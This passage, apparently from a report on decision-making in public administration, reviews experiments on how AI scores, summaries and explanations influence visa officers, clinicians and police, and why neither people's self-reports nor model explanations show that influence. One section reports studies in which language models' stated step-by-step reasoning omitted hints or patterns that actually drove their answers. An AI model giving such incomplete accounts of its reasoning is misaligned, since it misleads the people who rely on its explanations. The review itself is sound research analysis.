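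Noticing an influence is different from *resisting* it, which means keeping it from changing the decision. The stock experiment doesn't show that people tried to resist and failed, because participants were told that keeping or changing a ranking was equally acceptable. A participant may have noticed a persuasive argument and been happy to accept it. An officer may likewise follow a flag because she thinks it is right, and say so openly.

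The writing experiments are better evidence that resisting an AI's influence is difficult, because the researchers warned people that the suggestions were biased. *Annie, Are You Okay?* cites two other experiments that also suggest this. In one, telling people that an AI had written a message and tailored it to their personality did not remove the message's persuasive effect. In the other, labelling policy messages as AI-generated did not reduce the messages' influence, even on people who believed the labels.

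A person can also resist an influence without noticing it. The radiologists who recorded their own reading before seeing the AI's flags were less affected by the flags, and this order helped without requiring them to notice the influence. So an officer who reports feeling no influence may have resisted it strongly, not resisted it, or seen an output that happened to match her view.

### Confidence in a wrong answer

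Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether an AI's answer affects people's judgment of whether they know enough to decide. Across five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about minor visual details in films, such as the colour of a football team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions that the AI they used nearly always got wrong, so that relying on it could not be a sensible way to share the work.

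In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and those who could consult it declined 6%. In a later experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as a score does on an officer's screen, and the share of questions people declined fell from 35% to 1%.

In one of the experiments, participants also answered "How confident are you about your answer?" after every question, on a scale from 0 to 100. Average confidence was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. The higher confidence can't come mainly from people with AI declining fewer questions. People without AI declined 17% of the questions, and even if they had rated their confidence at zero on all of those, their average on the rest would have been only about 36.

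The researchers did not ask whether the AI had influenced the answers. Participants chose to consult it on about five of the six questions, so many of them presumably knew where their answers came from, but they misjudged how reliable those answers were. The group with AI attempted more questions and got fewer right, so some participants must also have abandoned a correct answer or one they could have worked out.

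When participants earned 10 cents for a correct answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, they consulted the AI slightly less and answered more accurately. In two of the three experiments with payments, people who had AI also declined more questions, though still far fewer than people without it. Real consequences may therefore make officers more careful than people in an unpaid online quiz. The questions were also unusual, and the experiments do not show what happens when the AI's advice is usually right. Newer AI models often answered most of these questions correctly.

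People may also be unable to judge how well an AI performs. In a 2019 study by Green and Chen, members of the public made predictions about defendants and loan applicants with the help of a risk assessment. They could not reliably judge the accuracy of their own predictions or the algorithm's, and they did not adjust how much they relied on the algorithm to match its performance. An officer with the same difficulty might accurately report that she relied on a score but be wrong about whether it was accurate enough to rely on.

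Visa officers often express "I don't know" by requesting another document or an interview. If a score makes an officer feel that she knows enough, she may never make the request, and her explanation will not mention the doubt she would otherwise have had.

### Forgetting which ideas came from the AI

In all of these experiments, people were questioned soon after they had used the AI, but Tim Zindulka and colleagues waited a week. In an experiment they reported in 2025, 184 people came up with ideas and developed them, sometimes alone and sometimes with a chatbot. The participants later had to say which ideas and texts they had produced with AI. They were less likely to identify the source correctly when AI had been involved, and they did worst when it had contributed only the idea or only its elaboration.

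That mixture is common in casework. A summary might mention a gap in an applicant's employment history. The officer checks the dates, confirms the gap and records it in her notes. When the applicant asks for an explanation months later, the note is accurate, but she may remember finding the gap herself and forget that the summary mentioned it first.

If she correctly remembers that the summary drew her attention to the gap, she still can't tell from that memory whether she would have found it unaided. But she would at least know to consider the question, whereas someone who has forgotten the source has no reason to suspect that the summary influenced them.

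### From online participants to officers

In these experiments, people had some awareness of an AI's influence on them. Investors reported more influence when personalised arguments swayed them more, and shoppers' rankings were somewhat related to what changed their ratings. But awareness was weakest when participants had the least to compare. It was better when they had recorded an earlier judgment, and worse when they had to imagine one or when the influence came through words they were writing themselves.

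The participants were mostly members of the public recruited online, and none of the tasks involved deciding a real person's case. A visa officer has rules to apply and documents to check, and may know a great deal about the cases in front of her. In the stock experiment, people who rated themselves as more expert reported less influence from the AI. Their judgments also tended to shift less, but the evidence for this was inconclusive. The child-protection workers in Douglas County kept to their own decisions even when these conflicted with a risk score. It would be a mistake to assume that an effect measured in shoppers or essay writers is the same size in visa officers or child-protection workers.

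The form of the output also matters, because several of the experiments used arguments or persuasive text, while many officers see only a number or a coloured label, which gives them less to be persuaded by. The closest match is an officer who reads an AI-written summary before the documents it describes, but even there the evidence comes from a shopping task in which people bought garbage bags for a hypothetical friend.

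Officers' working conditions probably make their reports of a system's influence less accurate than those of participants in the experiments. Officers see the same system's outputs for years. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* found that people who repeatedly interacted with biased AI systems became more biased themselves, so an officer's own idea of a normal file may come to reflect the system's. She may also have a reason to deny being influenced, particularly if she was trained not to be, whereas an online participant risks nothing by admitting that a chatbot changed her mind about a trolley problem.

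In the trolley experiment, the result about imagined judgments depends less on who took part than the size of the effect does. It shows a weakness in asking people who have already made a judgment what they would have decided without a particular influence. Officers may be better at answering this than the public, but their saying so would not be evidence of it. Researchers would have to give comparable groups of officers different outputs for the same files, ask what they would have decided without the outputs, and check whether their answers still followed the outputs they had seen.

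## Why explaining the system's output does not explain the officer's decision

Even a perfect explanation of how a system reached its score would not show how the score affected an officer's judgment. An office could provide such explanations to try to get round the limits of officers' self-knowledge. If the screen shows why an applicant scored 0.45, the officer can copy those reasons into her notes. She may then seem to have explained the system's part in her decision, but she has only explained how the system reached its score.

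### Two steps from the file to the decision

The system turns the applicant's data, x, into an output, n = f(x). The officer then makes her decision from that output and what she takes from the file, x′. Xu and Dean write this decision as y = g(n, x′). A complete explanation of the model describes f, but the output's influence on her depends on g.

Suppose three officers receive the same file, the same score and a complete and accurate explanation of how the system calculated it. One has already noticed the applicant's low funds and would refuse him whatever the score. Another would have granted the visa, but the score changes her mind. A third finds the score absurd and grants the visa. All three have the same explanation, so nobody could tell from it which officer the score influenced.

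An explanation of the system's output can still narrow down how the system influenced the officer. If she wrote down every factor in the explanation before she saw the score, she learned no new facts from the system, although she may have given those facts more weight once she knew that the system used them too. If the system used a factor she never considered, and she decided against its recommendation, she probably did not adopt its reasoning. Its influence is harder to determine in the common case where her reasons match the factors it used, because she may have taken them from the screen or found them independently in the same file.

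### What the numbers in an explanation mean

Many systems explain a score by *feature attribution*, which divides the score among the facts that went into it. For an invented visa applicant with an earlier refusal, low funds and a steady job, the explanation might be:

0.20 (base) + 0.18 (earlier refusal) + 0.12 (low funds) − 0.05 (steady job) = 0.45

The base is the score before the system uses these facts. It is often the average score of past applicants or the score of a reference applicant. The earlier refusal raised this applicant's score the most, and his job lowered it slightly.

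These figures do not show that an earlier refusal causes people to overstay, since refusals may simply be common among people who overstay for other reasons. They also do not show that 0.45 is a good estimate, because the contributions would add up to the score even if the score were wrong. Each contribution depends on who the applicant is compared with. Low funds may add 0.12 in a comparison with an average applicant, but would add almost nothing in a comparison with other people who have low funds. None of the figures describes the officer, who may have ignored the refusal and reacted only to the 0.45.

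The figures may not show what would happen if one fact changed. Suppose two systems both give 0.20 to a reference applicant with no earlier refusal, adequate funds and no steady job. In the first system, an earlier refusal always adds 0.18 and low funds always add 0.12. In the second, an earlier refusal on its own adds 0.06 and low funds on their own add nothing, but together they add 0.30. In both systems, a steady job subtracts 0.05.

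SHAP, a popular attribution method, averages what each fact adds across every possible order of the facts. In the second system, low funds add nothing if they come before the refusal and 0.24 if they come after it, which averages to 0.12. The refusal adds 0.06 if it comes first and 0.30 if it comes second, which averages to 0.18. So SHAP explains both systems' results for this applicant in the same way, although the systems would treat him differently if his circumstances changed.

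| Applicant with a steady job | Score in the first system | Score in the second system |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier refusal and low funds | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Earlier refusal, adequate funds | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| No earlier refusal, low funds | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Neither problem | 0.15 | 0.15 |

An officer who refuses anyone above 0.30 would conclude from the explanation that more money could not have led her to approve this application, because 0.45 minus 0.12 is still 0.33, but she would be wrong about the second system.

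The arithmetic in this example is exact, and the problem comes from splitting a combined effect into separate numbers. Explanations of large models usually have a further problem because they are estimates. LIME, another common method, makes small changes to a case, measures how the model's output changes, and fits a simple formula to the results. If the output varies erratically near that case, the formula can attribute it to the wrong fact. Fok and Weld (2023) point out in *In Search of Verifiability* that methods like LIME and SHAP are by definition approximations of how a model reasons.

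A model simple enough to need no approximation, such as the decision trees that Canada uses to sort visitor-visa applications, would give a more accurate account of how the system produced its output. It may do little to explain how that output influenced the officer, since Fok and Weld report that people have not made significantly better decisions with models they can read directly than with approximate explanations of models they can't.

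### When a language model writes its own reasons

A language model that summarises a file can also generate an explanation of its conclusion. That explanation may leave out what produced the conclusion, even if it sounds like a colleague explaining her thinking.

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed language models worked multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and their step-by-step explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers had similarly favored the stockings on the far right and explained their choice without mentioning position.

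Researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, ran a similar test in 2025 on models that reason at length before answering. They added a hint to each question, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer, and looked at the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. The hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning in 25% of those cases and in DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Newer models have replaced both, and the rates may well have changed. An office that buys a newer model would still need to test it before treating its stated reasons as complete.

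The researchers could detect these omissions because they could ask a model the same question with and without the hint, and the model did not remember its first answer. They could not repeat a decision this way with an officer, who would remember the file. It is therefore easier to check whether a language model has left an influence out of its explanation than to check whether the officer who read that explanation has left one out of their own.

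### Reasons that persuade whether or not they are right

A model explanation can also influence the decision. An officer who sees only a score of 0.45 has to search the file for something to justify it. If the screen also shows "earlier refusal", she can go straight to that refusal, confirm that it happened and cite it in her letter. Later she may remember the reason as her own, much as the people in Zindulka's experiment forgot which ideas had come from a chatbot. This claim about her memory is an inference, because experiments on model explanations mostly measure accuracy and trust, not whether people remember where their reasons came from. They do show that explanations lead people to accept wrong answers.

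*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested whether an AI's explanations help the people it advises, and did so more fairly than most earlier studies. In those studies the AI was much more accurate than the people, so anything that made them follow it more often would improve their results. Bansal's team chose questions on which the AI and unaided people did about equally well, and recruited 1,626 online workers to answer them. Some workers judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, and others answered logic questions from the American law school admission test.

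Everyone who had help saw the AI's answer and its confidence in that answer, and some also saw an explanation. The explanations were highlighted words or phrases for the reviews and a written argument of a sentence or two for the logic questions.

Help from the AI improved accuracy, but adding explanations produced no detectable further improvement. On the beer reviews, people working alone got 82% right and the AI got 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence got 89%, and those who also saw the words that had most influenced its answer got 88%. This average combines two opposite effects. Explanations of the AI's preferred answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they made people less accurate on the beer reviews and the logic questions. The book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could spot the AI's mistakes there.

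For the logic questions, a researcher wrote the arguments instead of the AI. The researcher adapted them from a test-preparation book, which explained only the correct answers, and made up a supporting argument for each wrong one. The arguments therefore had no connection with how the AI had reached its answer. They could still make a wrong answer look reasonable, and a participant who accepted the argument would have had a clear reason to give for her choice.

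The researchers also tried showing people arguments against the AI's answers when its confidence was low. This made people less likely to agree with those answers but did not significantly improve their accuracy, possibly because doubting an answer is easier than finding a better one.

People's opinions of an explanation do not reliably show how much it helps them. In Bansal's logic task, 63% of people who saw the arguments chosen in this way said the AI's assistance had helped them, compared with 45% of those who saw only its answer and confidence, yet the two groups were about equally accurate. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (2026) reports a similar reaction among clinicians treating sepsis, who found an AI more useful and were more confident in it when it listed the factors behind its recommendations.

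*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* compared intensive-care doctors' opinions of an AI's explanations with what the doctors prescribed. Each doctor chose doses of fluid and of a blood-pressure drug for a series of patients. For some patients the doctors saw only the clinical data, and for others they also saw what colleagues had prescribed, an AI's suggestion, or an AI's suggestion with the factors behind it. The AI's suggestions changed the doses, but the explanations did not noticeably add to that effect. How useful doctors said the explanations were did not correlate with whether the explanations had influenced their prescriptions.

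### Police officers who had the reason already

*‘Just like I thought’* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) reports an experiment that tested AI explanations on police officers in the Netherlands. The researchers invited about 400 officers, and 124 completed at least one of three scenarios about a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing. In each, the officer chose between two locations to help close off the area, and a mock AI system recommended one of them. The researchers had interviewed police beforehand to learn which location most officers would favour. They randomly varied whether the AI recommended that location or the other one, and whether it gave a reason.

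Officers rated their trust in each recommendation from 1 to 7.

| Recommendation | Average trust without a reason | Average trust with a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Against usual police judgment | 4.73 | 4.98 |
| In line with usual police judgment | 5.26 | 5.25 |

Officers trusted recommendations about 0.38 points more when the recommendations agreed with police judgment. Giving a reason for the recommendation made no significant difference. The odds that an officer followed a recommendation rose by a little over a quarter with each extra point of trust.

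Selten and colleagues conclude that police officers do not blindly trust AI but follow advice that confirms what they already think. This fits the Douglas County workers, who accepted scores they agreed with and explained away the rest. But the experiment measured trust more directly than influence. The researchers had planned a comparison group with no recommendation but left it out of the analysis, so the results do not show how many officers would have chosen differently without the AI. Officers' average trust in advice that contradicted their judgment was also above the middle of the scale, so they were not especially wary of it. The result for explanations is less certain than it looks, because its 95% confidence interval includes an increase in trust of 0.40 points, about as large as the effect of agreeing with the officer.

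One of the reasons the AI gave was that robbers often flee by the highway. The researchers had learned this from police officers, so it is a good explanation for police, but its influence on them is very hard to trace. An officer who chose the location near the highway and later said "because robbers use the highway" might be drawing on years of experience or repeating what she had just read on the screen, and she might not know which.

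### Clinicians who could see what a biased model was looking at

Explanations should be most useful when a model has learned a bad rule, because the explanations will then look wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely each was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

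Each clinician diagnosed two patients without AI, three with a reasonably accurate AI model, and three with models that the researchers had deliberately biased. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians also saw a heat map of the parts of the X-ray that the model had relied on. For the biased models, these included irrelevant features, such as the low bone density common in patients over 80.

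Without AI, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table gives the change from that figure in percentage points.

| AI the clinicians saw | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered only about two of the eleven points that clinicians lost when they used the biased models, and this difference was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a recovery of 7.2, so heat maps might help more than they appeared to, but even a recovery of 7.2 points would not make up the full loss.

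These clinicians had a broadly correct account of why the system gave its output, including grounds for rejecting it, but most of the harm remained. Jabbour commented that clinicians have to understand what an explanation is communicating. A patch of colour over the ribs shows which part of the image the model relied on, but the clinician has to work out that bone density can reveal a patient's age, and that the model is using age in place of signs of infection. A clinician who expects pneumonia may think she sees it in the same patch.

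A clinician who wrongly diagnosed pneumonia could still have cited the patient's cough and fever, but she could not have learned from the heat map whether she would have given them so much weight without the model.

### Explanations that make checking cheap

Some explanations do help people reject wrong answers. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people follow wrong advice partly because checking it takes effort. If checking an explanation takes as long as doing the task unaided, many people will do neither. An explanation should therefore reduce over-reliance when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check.

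Five studies with 731 people tested the idea by asking them which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

Highlighting the route did not detectably reduce over-reliance in small and medium-sized mazes. In the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, it reduced over-reliance and people became more accurate. Writing the same route out in words ("left, up, right") was no better than giving no explanation, because people had to trace it square by square. People also followed fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. In one version, the highlighted route changed colour after it crossed a wall, and nobody followed the AI's wrong answers. Only 15 people saw that version, but the result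 suggests that people rarely accept an answer they can see is wrong.

Fok and Weld argue more generally that an explanation improves a decision to the extent that it lets the person verify whether the recommendation is correct. They compare the maze to a class of problems in computer science whose solutions are slow to find but quick to check. They consider it largely irrelevant whether the explanation faithfully describes the system's reasoning, because a route that reaches the exit is correct however the AI found it.

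Fok and Weld support this with a table of earlier experiments covering 29 combinations of a task and a type of explanation. They looked for *complementary performance*, where a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. All five combinations in which the explanation allowed verification achieved it. In three of the other 24, people did outperform the AI, but they did just as well when they saw its answer and confidence without an explanation. The split is suspiciously clean, and Fok and Weld already knew the results when they judged which explanations allowed verification. They also describe verifiability as a matter of degree, but the table marks it only as present or absent. Still, verifiability is a plausible reason why explanations help in mazes and trivia quizzes but rarely in predicting crime or loan defaults.

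Most risk scores predict something an officer cannot check when she makes her decision. She can check whether an applicant really had an earlier refusal, and this is worth doing because the refusal may belong to someone else with the same name. But she cannot check whether he will overstay, and if she refuses him a visa, nobody will ever know whether he would have. Fok and Weld expect people in this position to be reassured by factors that match their intuitions and to explain away those that don't.

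Other outputs in casework are factual claims, and explanations of these can work like the highlighted route. If a system flags an employer's letter because the phone number on it belongs to a different company, the officer can look up the number. Once she confirms the mismatch, she no longer needs to trust the system, and the applicant has a specific fact to dispute. The flag may well have influenced her a lot, since she might never have checked the number without it. But she will probably report that influence correctly if she remembers that the system flagged the number. Such an explanation mainly improves her justification, by giving her a reason that doesn't depend on the system.

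### What newer trials add

Research since 2025 has not overturned this conclusion, though results in medicine initially seem more favourable. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 systematic review, found that explanations increased clinicians' trust or confidence in 24 of 33 assessments. Of 34 studies that measured decisions, 23 reported better diagnostic performance and four found no significant change.

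Those counts probably overstate how much explanations help. In one of the review's examples, the accuracy of neurosurgical diagnosis rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with help from an AI that included explanations. A gain like that may come from the AI's predictions rather than its explanations. In Jabbour's trial, clinicians improved by 4.4 points with an accurate model and heat maps, and by 2.9 points with the model alone. Counting studies also gives a weak study that found a small gain as much weight as a large trial that found none.

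Researchers can separate the effect of a prediction from the effect of its explanation by showing people the prediction first and the explanation afterwards. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) does this and concludes that the value of AI support depends on the task. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) also used stages, with ten sonographers who estimated fetal age from ultrasound images. The AI's predictions made their estimates much more accurate. Adding explanations helped some sonographers and made others worse, with no significant gain on average. With only ten participants, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. The variation still matters for anyone explaining a decision, because the same explanation affected different professionals differently, as we would expect from the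 two-step argument.

Pooled results outside medicine are less encouraging. A 2022 meta-analysis by Max Schemmer and colleagues found that explanations often did not improve decisions beyond what the AI's predictions achieved alone. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments on people working with AI and found that AI explanations made no significant difference to how well the two performed together.

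The problem is more serious when a language model writes the explanation, because it can produce a fluent argument for any conclusion. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) notes that people given long written explanations tend to believe plausible ones without checking whether they are accurate or logical. It proposes using that persuasive power selectively, by showing supporting explanations when a person trusts the AI too little.

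*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) varied how persuasive the explanations of an AI's predictions were. The explanations increased people's reliance on the predictions without meaningfully improving people's accuracy or how well their confidence matched it. Fewer people outperformed the AI when its explanations were persuasive than when they were neutral or absent. People who read persuasive explanations also took longer to decide, and their times varied more. A manager who treated time spent on a file as a sign of careful review would have judged these people more diligent, though on average they were no more accurate.

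## What training, warnings and forced reflection change

Offices that want to limit a system's influence often teach officers how it works, warn them that it makes mistakes, or make them stop and think before using its output. These measures may reduce over-reliance, so that officers follow the system less often when it is wrong. They may also make officers better at reporting how the system influenced them. Policies tend not to distinguish between these two possible benefits.

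An officer can make better decisions with a tool without becoming more aware of how it influences her, and the reverse is also possible. She may learn to check flags and follow fewer false ones, yet still not know which of her decisions a flag changed. A colleague may know that he adopts the tool's answer at the end of a long day and keep doing it. Experiments on training almost always measure only what people decide, not whether they know how the tool influenced them.

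### Doctors with 20 hours of training

In the summer of 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues in Pakistan ran a trial with 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on what large language models can do, how to write prompts for them, and how to evaluate their answers critically. Their paper, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, appeared in *NEJM AI* in 2026.

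Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult their normal reference sources and recommendations from ChatGPT, running GPT-4o. For half the doctors, chosen at random, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. The trial's registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes these errors as subtle but clinically significant, and as ones trained doctors should be able to identify.

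| Average result | Error-free advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Accuracy of the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

The adjusted differences come from a statistical model, so they differ from the simple gaps between the averages. The preprint reports a 95% confidence interval of 8.3 to 19.7 points for the drop in the reasoning score.

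These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the errors didn't affect the doctors' scores in the other three, the doctors lost about 28 points in the cases with errors. According to a summary in NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so some of the doctors may never have seen an error.

Both groups had taken the course, so the trial shows that wrong advice still harms trained doctors' performance, but not how much the course protected them. To measure that, researchers would have to train a random half of the doctors and then give everyone the same flawed advice. An earlier trial in Pakistan, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, has the same limit. Trained doctors scored 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% with conventional resources alone. The researchers concluded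 that AI education is critically needed, but everyone in the trial was trained, so the gain measures the value of having the model.

Qazi's trial measured doctors' over-reliance on ChatGPT by its effect on their diagnoses. It did not test whether they could report ChatGPT's influence. The scoring plan in AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025) required them to list findings for and against each diagnosis, but such a list justifies a diagnosis without explaining how ChatGPT influenced it. The errors lowered the doctors' scores even though the answer form prompted them to look for contrary evidence.

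### Automation bias or ordinary misinformation

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected that the result resembles the ordinary effect of wrong information. Doctors would presumably also score lower if a colleague or textbook misled them, so their lower scores do not prove that they deferred to a machine.

The objection is correct about what the trial can show, because no group received the same errors from a human source or worked without advice. The researchers could reply that the case notes contained enough information to expose the errors. If so, the doctors gave too little weight to better evidence, which would fit the definition of automation bias. But the registry entry describes what the researchers intended, and without an unaided group nobody knows how many doctors would have found the right diagnosis from the notes.

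Doctors may be vulnerable to wrong information from any source, not only from a language model. This matters to a hospital choosing a remedy, because a course on how language models work may then help doctors less than a habit of checking each recommendation against the patient's notes. It matters less to a patient who asks whether the advice changed a diagnosis. If a doctor adopted a wrong diagnosis because she read it on a screen, the advice influenced her, even if she would have believed a colleague just as readily.

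### A warning about the case at hand

In June 2026, Qazi's team reported a follow-up study, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. In it, 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. For every doctor, the recommendations in three of the cases contained deliberate errors. A random half of the doctors also saw a "nudge", which showed ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, meant to give them realistic expectations, and a rating of each recommendation as a number and a traffic light.

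The rating was the average confidence of three language models in the recommendation. According to the trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, a red light meant that this average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange meant that it was above that level but below 100%, and green meant that all three models were completely confident. A general safety warning stayed on the screen even when the light was green.

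Doctors who saw the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9, so the true benefit could be very small or quite large. The same doctors saw both parts of the nudge, so we can't tell from the trial which part helped. One of the three rating models in the registered plan was GPT-5.1, so the rating was not a fully independent check on ChatGPT's advice.

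The nudge is better than a general warning because it distinguishes between cases. A doctor who knows only that ChatGPT makes mistakes has the same reason to doubt all six recommendations, while a red light gives her a reason to spend more time on a particular one. But the light is another output, so if she changes her diagnosis after seeing red, she has to account for the influence of both the recommendation and the light. The reported results cover doctors' diagnostic scores, not whether they could explain these influences.

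### Practising with a system that fails

A trainer can tell people that a system may fail or let them see it fail. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested both approaches on 24 people who ran a simulated industrial process. An automated aid raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some participants saw the aid miss faults, while the rest only heard that it might fail.

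People who had experienced misses monitored the alarms less complacently and made fewer omission errors. But they were no better at checking the aid's diagnoses and made no fewer commission errors. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a modest improvement, but the pattern makes sense if people learn to guard against the kind of failure they have seen. A visa officer who has practised on files where the system missed a forged letter may open more letters but be just as quick to accept a false fraud alert.

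Teaching people about the bias had nearly the opposite effect in Skitka's experiment with individual students and pairs. Students trained on automation bias and the errors it causes made fewer commission errors but no fewer omission errors. A lesson about false directives is easier to act on because seeing the directive on the screen can remind the student to check it. When the aid misses something, nothing appears on the screen to remind them.

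Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, states that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. That is compatible with these results if "prevent" means "eliminate", since both kinds of training reduced some errors and left others. An office might reasonably use both to reduce officers' mistakes, but neither experiment tested whether people could say afterwards which of their responses the aid had changed.

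Practice has one advantage over casework in teaching an officer about herself, because the trainer knows the right answer to every practice file and can show her exactly where she made a mistake by following the system. She rarely learns of these mistakes in ordinary work.

### Holding people to account

In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested the effect of accountability on students in the same kind of simulated flight. Students who expected to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer automation-related errors than students who did not. Mosier and colleagues had found no such effect when they varied how accountable professional pilots were, possibly because pilots already feel responsible for an aircraft and an experimenter's instructions add little. Visa officers and doctors may be more like the pilots than the students in this respect.

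What officers are held accountable for also affects how much they rely on a tool. An office that counts completed files gives an officer a reason to decide quickly, and following the output is usually the quickest way. If her supervisor asks for a written reason only when she overrides the tool, agreeing with it is easier than disagreeing, so this kind of accountability may increase her reliance.

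Accountability could also make an officer less candid about how a score influenced her. If she expects to defend a decision, she has good reason to collect supporting facts, which should improve her justification, but less reason to look for signs that the score swayed her. The student experiment measured errors, so it offers no evidence about this.

### What people know about AI

Education about AI might have more effect than a brief warning. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in a journal in 2024) examined how reliance varies with people's background in AI. In this survey experiment, 9,000 adults in nine countries had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each pictured aircraft as friendly or hostile. After answering, they usually saw a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. Some of the recommendations were wrong.

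Horowitz and Kahn combined people's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it into one index. People with the lowest scores had about a 20% chance of switching their answer after AI advice. The chance rose to 25% for people with moderate scores and fell to 16% for those with the highest scores. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident about it.

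If the curve reflects cause and effect, a short introductory course could make some officers rely more on a system by taking them from ignorance to shallow familiarity. But the researchers compared people who already had different backgrounds in AI, and who may also have differed in other ways, rather than teaching anyone about it. The results at the top of the knowledge scale are also uncertain, because only 25 people in the sample answered both knowledge questions correctly.

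Switching less often is not necessarily better, since some switches correct mistakes. Among people who had done badly in the practice rounds, about half of the switches made by those with the least AI background were corrections, compared with nearly 70% for those with the most. This is better evidence that AI background goes with good judgment about advice, but it also doesn't show that one causes the other.

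In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, where they learn about AI. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The table covers the easier rounds in which the AI contradicted a person's first answer.

| Outcome, as a share of these rounds | Public | Cadets |
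|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Kept a wrong answer although the AI was right | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The percentages in the first row are low partly because they include rounds in which the AI was right. In rounds with wrong advice, the researchers estimate that the public followed the advice 18.2% of the time and cadets 8.3%, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores.

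The cadets were better at resisting wrong advice but no better at accepting correct advice. They switched 8.5% of the time when told the adviser had been extensively tested, compared with 4.6% when told testing was still under way. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst made no significant difference in either group.

Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove training caused the difference. West Point selects its students, and the cadets identified 77% of aircraft correctly in practice, compared with 52% for the public. The cadets also took the survey in 2025, three years after the other respondents, when more people had used AI tools. Both surveys measured reliance directly by recording people's answers before and after the advice, but neither was designed to test whether people could report the advice's influence without that record.

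### Making people think first

Training depends on an officer remembering it and making the effort to apply it when she is busy. A *cognitive forcing function* instead changes the procedure so that she has to think before accepting an answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) explains that the idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and a rule that doctors name an alternative before settling on a diagnosis.

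Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested three forms of forced reflection in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They asked 199 people to replace an ingredient in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI. Some had to make their own choice before seeing the AI's, some had to wait for its recommendation, and some had to click a button to request it. The researchers compared these designs with simpler ones that showed the recommendation and an explanation straight away.

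Designs that made people think reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. But people tended to dislike the designs that helped them most, so an office that chose its software by staff satisfaction might reject the safer option. The designs mainly helped people with a high *need for cognition*, a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking, so the officers who most need a push to think may gain least from it. Too much friction can also increase people's mental load or make them worse at the task.

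The three versions give an officer different evidence for explaining a decision, though the experiment did not measure this. After a forced wait, she knows only that she had time to think. If she had to click a button to see the output, the click shows that she asked for it, but not that it affected her decision. If she had to decide before seeing the output, she has a record of her initial view to compare with her final decision. Requiring officers to decide first could therefore reduce over-reliance and also improve their accounts of the system's influence.

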